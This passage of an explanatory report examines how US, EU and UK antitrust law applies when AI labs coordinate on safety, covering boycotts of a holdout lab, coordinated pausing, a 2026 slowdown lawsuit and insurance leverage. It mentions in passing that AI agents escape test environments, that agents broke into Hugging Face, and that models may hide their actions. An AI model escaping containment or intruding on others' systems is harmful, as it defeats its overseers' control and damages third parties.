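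Defendants who avoid the per se rule can still lose. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), fewer than 100 dentists had agreed not to send patients' x-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether a treatment was necessary. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that per se treatment generally applies where companies with market power boycott suppliers or customers to keep them from dealing with a competitor. The dentists were not doing that, so the Court applied the rule of reason, but it still ruled against them. Insurers had been unable to get the x-rays in two Indiana towns where the Federation was strong. With this evidence of actual harm, the FTC did not need an elaborate analysis of the market.

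The dentists also argued that Indiana law forbade insurers' staff to evaluate x-rays. The Court found no such law, but said that even if a practice is illegal, that does not by itself justify collusion among competitors to stop it. So labs that catch a holdout breaking California's SB 53 can report it to the state, but the violation does not entitle them to punish the holdout together.

### Agreements through a middleman

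Companies can make an illegal agreement without speaking to each other if someone carries messages between them. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The company in the middle is the hub, its separate deals with suppliers or customers are the spokes, and an understanding among those suppliers or customers is the rim.

The leading modern example is *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Wood 2000), a decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago. Toys "R" Us sold about a fifth of all toys in the United States. Its average mark-up was 30%, while warehouse clubs such as Costco marked toys up by about 9%. In 1992 the retailer met each of its main suppliers separately and told them that it might not stock products they also sold to the clubs. The suppliers were reluctant because the clubs were a growing market, and any manufacturer that gave them up alone would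 lose sales to its competitors.

Toys "R" Us therefore reassured each manufacturer about the others. One of its executives testified to passing along the message "I'll stop if they stop", and manufacturers' executives confirmed that they had restricted sales because their competitors would do the same. The retailer later handled complaints about manufacturers that did not keep to the restrictions. Regular items, which shoppers could compare directly with those at Toys "R" Us, fell from over 90% of the clubs' Mattel purchases in 1989 to none by 1993.

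The retailer argued that each manufacturer had its own reason to please its largest customer. Wood accepted that some evidence supported this, but upheld the FTC's finding that at least seven manufacturers had agreed with one another through Toys "R" Us. The manufacturers had acted against their separate interests, and there was direct evidence of the reassurances. The FTC (1998) said it was leaving intact a trader's right to announce its own terms, but the retailer had gone further by organising its suppliers' responses.

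A shared supplier, insurer, auditor or investor could become the hub of a conspiracy among AI labs. An insurer can tell every lab that it requires an outside assessment, but it should not tell one lab that the others will turn away a particular holdout if that lab does too. That kind of reassurance was the best evidence against Toys "R" Us, though the collective action problem makes it tempting.

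### Why public safety is a weak defence

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a public-safety defence in 1978. Labs would naturally offer a similar one, since they would be trying to prevent a disaster, whereas the toy manufacturers were protecting a retailer's prices. According to MTSU's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society's code of ethics forbade members to quote a price early in their dealings with a client. The society claimed that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous designs. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It accepted that engineers' work often affects public safety but would not make an exception for them.

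Congress chose competition as the general rule. Under the decision, a private group cannot overrule Congress because it thinks competition is too dangerous in its own industry, even though safety is important. The Indiana dentists lost for a similar reason when they argued that insurers who received x-rays would make bad decisions about patients' care.

A lab could distinguish its case from *Professional Engineers* by pointing out that a client can inspect a bridge design or hire another engineer, but strangers cannot protect themselves from a swarm of hostile AI agents. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an agreement when the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the transaction. The moral distinction seems right, but *Professional Engineers* also involved risks to third parties, since people who never hired an engineer can die when a bridge collapses.

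Boycotts with a political aim have sometimes escaped the Sherman Act. *A Market Power Test for Noncommercial Boycotts* discusses a federal appeals court's decision to exempt a boycott by the National Organization for Women, which had urged groups not to hold conventions in states, including Missouri, that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. But the organisation did not compete with Missouri's hotels. When lawyers in Washington, DC, stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees, the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal in 1990, despite their argument that poor defendants would get better representation. Like those lawyers, labs that shut out a competitor stand to gain commercially, even if they also have other aims.

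*Professional Engineers* does leave room for ethical rules that promote competition, which makes some safety measures easier to defend than others. Buyers can't easily tell which lab monitors its agents well. A common test that shows them helps labs compete on safety, much as a fuel economy rating helps car makers compete on efficiency. The dentists lost partly because they withheld information from their customers. An agreement to publish test results gives customers more information, so its defenders can point to a benefit that the rule of reason recognises.

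### What a standards body has to do

Even so, competitors can use a standard to exclude a rival. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a proposal to allow plastic conduit for wiring under the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. The recruits sat together at the annual meeting and took instructions from organisers. The campaign broke none of the association's rules, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

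The largest steel conduit maker argued that antitrust law protected its actions as lobbying, because governments used the code. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a private association whose members have a commercial interest in its decision is not a legislature. Companies may still join together to ask a real legislature for a law that hurts their rivals. The Court also said that private standards can have real benefits, and that courts judge them under the rule of reason when the standards body relies on objective expert judgment and its procedures keep interested members from biasing the result.

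This suggests that an AI standards body should publish its technical criteria, prevent labs from dominating its membership, and let a lab challenge its decisions. A federal statute on joint research and standards development supports the same approach. Felstead notes that it guarantees rule-of-reason review to standards organisations that follow its terms. These require openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus decisions. But the statute protects the organisation, not the participating companies, so a lab that packs a vote could still face antitrust liability.

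It also matters whether members of a standards group refuse to deal with a company that fails its standard. Radiant Burners, a maker of gas heaters, alleged that the American Gas Association had denied its heater a seal of approval after tests that were not objective, and that utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for it. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed the company's boycott claim to proceed. In 1989, however, a federal appeals court ruled against surgeons who had sued the American Academy of Ophthalmology for describing a new kind of eye surgery as experimental. The Academy had published an opinion that its members and hospitals were free to ignore.

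### One refusal in four versions

Suppose Lab A and Lab B compete with a holdout that won't admit embedded evaluators. The holdout pays to use both labs' models to help write its code, and it rents computing capacity from a cloud company that also serves both labs.

In the first version, Lab A closes the holdout's account without consulting anyone. The legal risk is low, because *Colgate* protects a decision made alone. The risk would rise if Lab A had monopoly power and ended a profitable relationship without a convincing reason, as in *Aspen Skiing*. It would also rise if there were evidence that Lab B had promised to cut off the holdout too.

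In the second, Lab A and Lab B agree to close the holdout's accounts. The risk is high because two competitors have combined against a third. Whether the per se rule applies probably depends on how much the holdout needs access to their models. If A and B have most of the market for advanced coding models, the agreement resembles the older boycott cases. If the holdout can switch to an equally good model within a week, *Northwest Wholesale* makes the rule of reason more likely, but the labs would still need a benefit to competition that justified acting together.

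Companies that join a coalition can go from deciding individually whether to deal with a rival to deciding together. An article in ProMarket argues that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations a powerful model to help them secure their software, risks violating section 1 of the Sherman Act. Anthropic's own choice of partners is separate from any decision the partners make together, such as which companies to leave out.

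The third version carries the most legal risk. Lab A and Lab B jointly ask the cloud company to stop serving the holdout, and it agrees. Competitors have then persuaded a supplier to withhold something the holdout needs to compete, which is very like what happened to Klor's. Asking separately would not help if the cloud company told each lab what the other had said and collected their promises to support the ban, because it would then be acting like Toys "R" Us. The answer changes if the cloud company decides for itself. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court held that evidence that a supplier dropped a dealer after other dealers complained does not by itself prove an agreement. So Lab A may report what it knows about the holdout, and the cloud company may enforce its own published policy.

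In the fourth version, an open standards body publishes a test for monitoring AI agents, and a bank, a hospital group and a government agency each decide to buy only from labs that pass. The risk is low even if the holdout loses all three customers. It would be much higher if the buyers promised one another to reject the holdout, or if A and B had controlled the vote and written a test that their own products would pass and the holdout's would fail. The fourth version could put more pressure on the holdout than the first, yet it carries about as little risk, because antitrust risk depends mainly on how the companies reached their decisions.

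### Coordinated pausing

Labs could also agree to limit their own work. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Under their proposal, if a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Researchers then study the capability and put safeguards in place, and work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

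Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise this, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What the labs promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing. Each lab decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They promise one another to commission tests, report failures and pause | High, and possibly illegal per se as a limit on output |
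| Mutual auditor | Each lab promises a shared auditor to pause if its own or another lab's model fails | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still substantial |
| Legal requirement | Nothing to one another. The law orders them to pause | None from obeying the law |

Even with a shared auditor, one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work, so the antitrust problem remains. Lawyers for the labs could argue that a court should judge the arrangement under the rule of reason because the tests are objective and the auditor is independent. They could add that judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, and no court has much experience with a pause triggered by a safety test. If they won that argument, they would still have to contend with *Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the defense that competitive bidding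 would endanger public safety.

The federal statute that protects joint research would probably cover labs that design a test together or exchange benchmarks, but Felstead points out that it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead also examines a promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but assisting the other project would presumably require that project's consent, which would create an agreement between the two.

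Felstead identifies a deeper problem. Labs will trust a pause only if it has commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for cheating, and all of these also help a plaintiff prove that the labs agreed and on what terms. The dress makers' guild had a version of each. Its inspectors, audits, tribunals and fines made the boycott effective and gave the FTC the basis for its case. A looser pause would be easier to defend in court, but also easier for a lab to abandon when a rival seemed about to pull ahead.

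Labs may be able to keep some of the verification without the agreement. Each could separately publish a rule for pausing its own development, triggered only by its own models' test results, and let evaluators report publicly on whether it followed the rule. Rivals could read the reports and draw their own conclusions. This would suit labs that need only assurance about what their rivals are doing, and it is close to the conduct that *Brooke Group* treats as lawful. The legal risk would be greater if the labs had negotiated the rules with each other or exchanged confidential development plans through the evaluators. This approach also includes no penalty, so it would do little about a lab that intends to race whatever the others do.

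### How EU and UK law differ

American labs that sell in Europe must also comply with European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices". Companies engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they never settle on a plan. Parallel behaviour alone is lawful, but a single meeting at which competitors exchange sensitive information can be enough for a violation. European law therefore gives labs somewhat less room than American law does for private conversations about each other's intentions.

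EU competition law gives companies more room to justify an agreement. Under Article 101(3), they can defend even a serious restriction if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999, the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement under which washing machine makers and importers with a combined market share of over 90% would stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission counted the environmental benefit as well as customers' savings on electricity. This is probably the closest European precedent for an agreement to keep a harmful product off the market.

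An agreement to stop developing new models would be harder to defend than the washing machine makers' agreement, because those companies kept competing to build better machines. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Labs would have to show that their pause made AI safer and was not a way to avoid expensive work.

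The EU is stricter than the United States about refusals by a single powerful company. Article 102 forbids the abuse of a dominant position, and a company can be dominant with a smaller market share than American courts usually require. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make an electric car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car displays. The Court held that if a dominant company has opened a platform to outside developers, it may be abusing its position when it denies one of them access, even if that developer can survive without it. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. A dominant lab could use this exception against a customer that was attacking its systems, but it would have more trouble using it against a holdout that had only refused to admit evaluators to its own offices.

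Neither the EU nor the UK normally awards triple damages, although both can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The UK's Competition Act 1998 follows the EU rules fairly closely, with two prohibitions and a similar exemption for agreements with sufficient benefits. The Competition and Markets Authority has said it will count benefits to all UK consumers when it assesses agreements to fight climate change, but this concession doesn't extend to AI safety. Ministers can go further and exclude an agreement from the first prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", as they did in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate supplies during the pandemic. Such an order needs no new Act of Parliament, but it would not protect the labs in an American or EU court.

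## The 2026 slowdown lawsuit and the ways to obtain legal clearance

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI) in the federal court for Northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok across the country. They make a single claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They say that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and that this agreement restricts output and quality as any other cartel does. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

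### An agreement made in public

The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Buist* rely on executives' statements and press reports to argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no informer or leaked email, which plaintiffs usually look for because cartels tend to meet in private. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) sets out the lawyers' chronology. Within about an hour of Amodei's essay, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman then backed the idea and promised OpenAI would take the first of Amodei's three steps, and Hassabis also endorsed the essay. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

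The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman answered that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint uses Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

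The public replies look like weak evidence of an agreement. An executive can think the industry should slow down without promising a rival to do so, and the step Altman accepted on 12 September, admitting outside evaluators, does not limit anyone's training. OpenAI also launched a range of new products before the end of the month. The private contacts are more dangerous for the defendants. According to the complaint, a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July, the same month in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A jury can infer a deal from facts such as regular meetings followed by matching announcements. But the group may have discussed only how to test models, and the July statement called on the government to support a global slowdown, which companies are free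 to request together.

If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal messages and find out which it was. That may worry the labs more than the public statements do.

The suit is narrower than the headlines suggest. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not call the safety concerns fake. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. They object to collective restraint replacing each company's own accountability, which they call a "shortcut". This objection follows the law fairly closely. After *Professional Engineers*, the labs would gain little by proving that they were sincere.

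### The problem of proving harm

Subscription prices did not go up, so the plaintiffs have to show that subscribers got less for the same money. Their theory, a "quality-adjusted overcharge", is that people pay for the best models and for steady improvements, so if developers agree to slow those improvements, the monthly fee buys less than it would have under competition.

To put a figure on this, an expert witness would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the agreement and what the difference was worth to a subscriber. That would be hard even years later. The plaintiffs sued within a week, and they concede that no effect on finished products has appeared yet. They argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release. This may be enough for an injunction, since the Clayton Act allows injunctions against threatened harm,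 but damages require an injury that has already happened.

Still, small losses add up in a class action. To use invented numbers, suppose a jury found that a slowdown had made each subscription worth $1 a month less for six months, and that the class had 10 million members. The loss would be $60 million, and the companies would owe triple that, or $180 million.

As of 3 October, according to Levine, the plaintiffs had served all four defendants and no judge had certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, is on 23 December. The defendants can take some encouragement from a similar suit, in which ChatGPT users sued Microsoft for allegedly undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that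 a federal judge in California dismissed the users' antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration. However, that case concerned a supply contract, and an alleged pact among four direct competitors is a more conventional target for section 1.

### What to learn from it before pressing a holdout

A holdout would be a more dangerous plaintiff than the subscribers. If several labs persuaded a cloud company to drop it, the holdout could prove its losses with bills from a more expensive replacement and a list of customers it lost during the outage. Unlike the subscribers, it would not have to estimate how good another company's model might have been. It would also have the money and motive to pursue the case for years.

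An agreement between labs can be unlawful even if they make it in public. Under *Colgate*, a lab may announce its own policy on selling model access. But if it writes that it will cut off a named holdout once other labs commit to doing the same, it has made an offer, and a rival that replies "we're in" may have accepted it. The safest course for the rival is to say nothing about the proposal and, if it has its own reasons for adopting a policy, to publish that policy and those reasons later.

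Meetings need as much care as posts. A working group on how to test a model's ability to hide its actions has an obvious purpose that doesn't involve the holdout. If someone at the meeting asks who is still selling to the holdout, the group's lawyer should stop the discussion and record that they did. Asking the government for permission can still make sense despite *Buist*. The inference from Amodei's request is unfair, because it would punish a company for checking whether its plans were legal, and a judge may give it little weight. The inference becomes stronger only if a company asks for clearance and then acts before getting an answer.

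### The argument over an exemption

Amodei thought that the government could mediate discussions between labs "or at least enable" them, and that it would need to issue a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but did not need an exemption or new legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The two may disagree less than it seems. Altman was describing work to show outsiders that a lab's models are safe, which a lab can begin without anyone's permission. Amodei's plan eventually calls for labs to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, which is much riskier.

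The request seems to have grown after that. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from an established company, so the administration is accusing the leading labs of wanting to protect their lead. The accusation has some merit, because a joint limit on new models would leave the companies with the best existing models in front, and those companies would be writing the limit.

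Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the companies' sincerity because they ask Washington both for more safety regulation and for antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits themselves. The two requests are compatible, since a lab that wants everyone to slow down would prefer a law that binds all its rivals and might want permission for a private agreement while it waits. But the same requests would also suit a lab that wanted to raise the cost of entering the market, so Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, though it proves nothing about any one company.

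Other critics object more to the companies' power than to their motives. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such an exemption to the most powerful companies in history, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition, as Huamani reports. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer in *Buist*, objects on safety grounds, saying that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. Both men would leave safety rules to public authorities, but the federal government has not written such rules, and Trump has rejected calls for them.

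Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too, though more of them would like some official help. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically mixed group of experts whether labs that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. The most common answer was that the labs need no exemption but guidance from the agencies would be useful. One expert thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and asked for "prompt (!)" replies to companies that request clearance. The expert also warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

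Another respondent opposed letting agencies or courts excuse a loss of competition in exchange for greater public safety. In this expert's view, *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids such balancing, the agencies have no expertise in it, and accepting safety as an excuse would lead to accepting other social goals. The expert still wanted the agencies to issue guidance, which they can amend or withdraw more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. At least one contributor would accept an exemption, on the grounds that explicit coordination without one would gradually weaken competition.

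None of these positions helps much with a holdout. The waiver Amodei wants would cover conversations about safety, and a lab would be foolish to read it as permission to organise a boycott.

### Existing routes to clearance

Labs can find out whether antitrust law allows their joint safety work without waiting for Congress. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for such work than the waiver debate suggests, and that the existing ways to get legal clearance offer widely different degrees of protection.

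| Route | What a lab gets | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan | The FTC, a state or a private party sues |
| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC or its staff gives a view of a plan | The Justice Department, a state or a private party sues |
| Registered standards body | Single instead of triple damages, for the body itself | Anyone sues, and participating labs still risk triple damages |
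| Federal guidance on collaborations | A general account of what the agencies will tolerate | Anyone sues, including the agencies |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A defence in federal and state antitrust cases, private suits included | The government refuses to sponsor the agreement, or a lab acts outside its terms |

To get a business review letter, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out and supply any documents the Department requests. The Department may say that it has no present intention to sue, say that it probably would, or decline to answer. It keeps the right to change its mind, but says it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. The process commonly takes months but can go much faster in an emergency. In April 2020, the Department used a procedure with a seven-day target to clear medical distributors'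 plan to coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic.

Such a letter would suit a group of labs that wanted to build a shared test or exchange reports of dangerous behaviour by AI agents. The request should explain what information the labs will exchange and what they will do with it. The Department would probably refuse to approve a plan to punish a holdout that fails the test, and the holdout could read the plan because the Department publishes requests. Letters can also lose value when an administration changes. In 2015 the Department approved a patent policy of the IEEE, an engineering standards body, but in 2020 new officials issued a supplement that withdrew much of the original letter's assurance.

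The FTC's procedure is similar. The commissioners answer questions that are new or important, and staff answer the rest, although a staff opinion doesn't bind the commissioners. If the commissioners later withdraw an opinion they issued, the FTC will not proceed against a company that relied on it in good faith and promptly stops the conduct. The FTC normally refuses to advise on conduct that a government agency is already investigating, or on questions that would take an extensive investigation to answer. A proposal that depended on how dangerous a particular model was could easily require such an investigation.

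An open standards body can get more lasting protection by registering under the federal statute on joint research and standards development. To register, it must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work. If it later loses a case over conduct described in the notice, it pays only the actual loss. This cap also applies to claims under state antitrust law, but it doesn't cover companies that take part in the work and stand to profit from the standard, including nearly every frontier lab. A registered joint research venture is better for the labs because the cap covers its members. They could use one to design a test, but not to agree on a limit to development.

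The agencies currently have no general guidelines on collaborations among competitors. Their previous guidelines, published in 2000, included a safe zone for many joint projects whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. Early in 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones, to which state attorneys general made a submission. Even if new guidelines were permissive, the states would be free to disagree. A state attorney general can sue under the state's own antitrust law, and under federal law for triple damages on behalf of the state's residents.

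Only the last route in the table addresses suits by both the states and private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president, or an official acting for the president, sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to meet a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the same purpose. Companies that keep to the agreement then have a defence in antitrust cases. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 for an agreement on pandemic medical supplies. Another agreement could plausibly cover AI agents that attack computer networks, without new legislation. But the administration would have to want the agreement, and one that accuses the labs of trying to keep out competitors is unlikely to sponsor it.

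### What legal threats did to earlier coalitions

Three recent coalitions show that members may leave long before a judge rules. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance began in 2021, when eight large insurers and reinsurers, with United Nations support, promised to bring the emissions associated with the businesses they insured to net zero by 2050. It grew to about 30 members. Munich Re left in March 2023, saying that insurers could do very little together on climate without material antitrust risk. On 15 May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members about possible antitrust violations and demanded documents. By the end of the month, six of the eight founders had left, including AXA, the chair.

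The attorneys general broke up the alliance by sending a letter, with almost no effort or expense. Nobody had sued the insurers, and no court ever ruled on whether the alliance was legal. In July the alliance stopped requiring members to set targets, and in April 2024 it shut down. The United Nations replaced it with a discussion forum whose members make no joint commitments.

The advertisers' coalition had a better legal case and collapsed even faster. The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, or GARM, in 2019 to help brands keep their ads away from harmful content. X, Musk's social network, sued the federation and several advertisers in August 2024, alleging that they had used GARM to organise a boycott. Within days the federation suspended GARM, which had only a tiny staff, and said that the dispute had drained its resources. In March 2026, 19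 months after GARM closed, a federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit because X had not shown the kind of injury that antitrust law covers.

The advertisers' victory offers some reassurance to customers who jointly refuse to buy from a holdout, but less to rival labs, because the advertisers did not compete with X. It also did not settle the matter with the government. When the advertising group Omnicom wanted to buy its competitor Interpublic in 2025, the FTC allowed the merger on condition that the company not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers over their political views. Large technology companies need merger approvals too, so an agency that dislikes a safety coalition can penalize its members when they seek approval, without suing the coalition.

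The asset managers' case has gone furthest. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, which together held large stakes in the main American coal producers. The states alleged that the three had used their shares and their membership of climate coalitions to push the producers into cutting output, and that this had raised electricity prices. The federal antitrust agencies filed a statement supporting the states' legal theory. In August 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead, without finding that the allegations were true. The ruling exposed the companies to a long and expensive search of their records. Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, but BlackRock and State Street did not join the settlement.

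By then much of the coordination had ended. Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in December 2022, two years before the suit. BlackRock left in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its work a few days later.

Members also had reasons to leave besides the legal risk. Texas and other states had threatened to withdraw public money from financial companies with climate policies, and some members may have welcomed an excuse to drop a costly promise. But a coalition against an unsafe lab would face much the same incentives. Each member would pay its own legal bills while everyone shared the benefit, so the first serious threat would give every member a reason to leave, and each departure would make the remaining members easier targets. A cloud company or insurer that has adopted a safety condition for its own commercial reasons has less reason to drop it when another company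 does.

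## Insurance requirements

An insurer has a more direct interest in a lab's safety than most others with leverage over the lab, because it pays part of the bill when something goes wrong. It covers certain losses up to a maximum, called the limit, in return for a premium. Before selling a policy, an underwriter, who decides which risks to accept and at what price, asks how the customer manages its risks. A lab might have to say who can switch off its monitoring, or how often its agents have escaped a test environment. False answers can give the insurer grounds to cancel the policy.

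The underwriter can then charge a careful lab less or add an exclusion, which removes a class of loss from the policy. The insurer may also send inspectors during the year and refuse to renew the policy if the lab ignores them.

This works only on companies that want insurance, but the companies they deal with can make it necessary by demanding proof of cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example from shipping. Nearly all major oil terminals admit only tankers insured against spills and collisions. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Governments imposed the sanctions, but they worked because terminals already required proof of cover.

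### Insuring the lab or its customers

Insurers could refuse to cover the holdout itself. The holdout could then look for a less demanding insurer or pay its own losses, perhaps through a captive, an insurance company it owns. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for years, and CSIS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored them. A captive is unlikely to impose safety conditions its parent dislikes.

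Directors' and officers' insurance may give insurers a little more influence, because it protects executives' own savings. Anthropic is a Delaware company (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Delaware companies generally can't reimburse directors for damages in a suit brought on the company's behalf, but they can buy insurance that covers those damages. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's costs for this kind of insurance are rising. But since 2022, Delaware has also let companies use captive insurers for it, with some restrictions.

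The other route is through insurance for the businesses that use the holdout's models. These customers often need insurance more than the lab does. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims, and other labs offer similar terms. A bank that pays $2 million a year for a model and loses $50 million because of the model's errors would bear at least $48 million of the loss itself. If the bank's insurer refuses to cover the holdout's model, the bank has a good reason to buy from another lab.

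This second route can put pressure on a holdout that buys no insurance, if the holdout sells to businesses. It would do little to a lab funded by consumer subscriptions or investors, and it mostly doesn't cover models that a lab hasn't released. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke in, so no customer's insurer could demand better containment.

### AI exclusions and specialist cover

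Many business insurance policies still don't mention AI, so they may cover losses from it by default, which insurance lawyers call "silent" cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' wordings didn't mention AI and that no clear standard had emerged.

Insurers are preparing to address AI explicitly in their policies, mostly by excluding it. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of requests. Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG all filed, although AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Most of the filings rely on three optional forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*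 (Jergler, 2026) gives the publisher's description of the forms.

| Form | Part of the policy it changes | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

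*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first form defines generative AI as a trained machine-based system that can create content or responses, including text and code. This definition covers every frontier lab's main products. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a plaintiff could make a company lose its coverage under this wording just by mentioning AI in a complaint. ISO confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

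Nobody knows yet how many insurers will use the forms. An insurance lawyer Jergler interviewed expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would rather charge extra for AI than lose customers over an exclusion. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. The month before, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, had warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

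None of these exclusions puts pressure on a holdout in particular. A hospital loses the same cover whether its model comes from a lab with embedded evaluators or from one that refuses them. It may use less AI, but the exclusion gives it no reason to change supplier. To put pressure on the holdout, an insurer would have to restore the cover for customers whose model developer meets a named standard. For example, it could waive the exclusion if the developer has published an independent assessment in the past three months.

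Specialist insurers come closest to this. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells up to $50 million of cover per customer, provided the customer's AI agents pass AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard with outside tests every quarter. One policyholder is ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Armilla offers up to $25 million. Dawson and Wahl (2026), writing on the company's behalf in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, say its underwriters use outside evaluations and evidence that a customer follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. (This ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, which is unrelated to the exclusion forms.) Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays out when a model performs below an agreed level.

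These insurers mainly check the product that a customer deploys. Testing a voice agent provides little evidence of whether the developer of the underlying model monitors its own agents during training. An insurer that wanted its requirements to cover that conduct would also have to ask for the developer's assessment.

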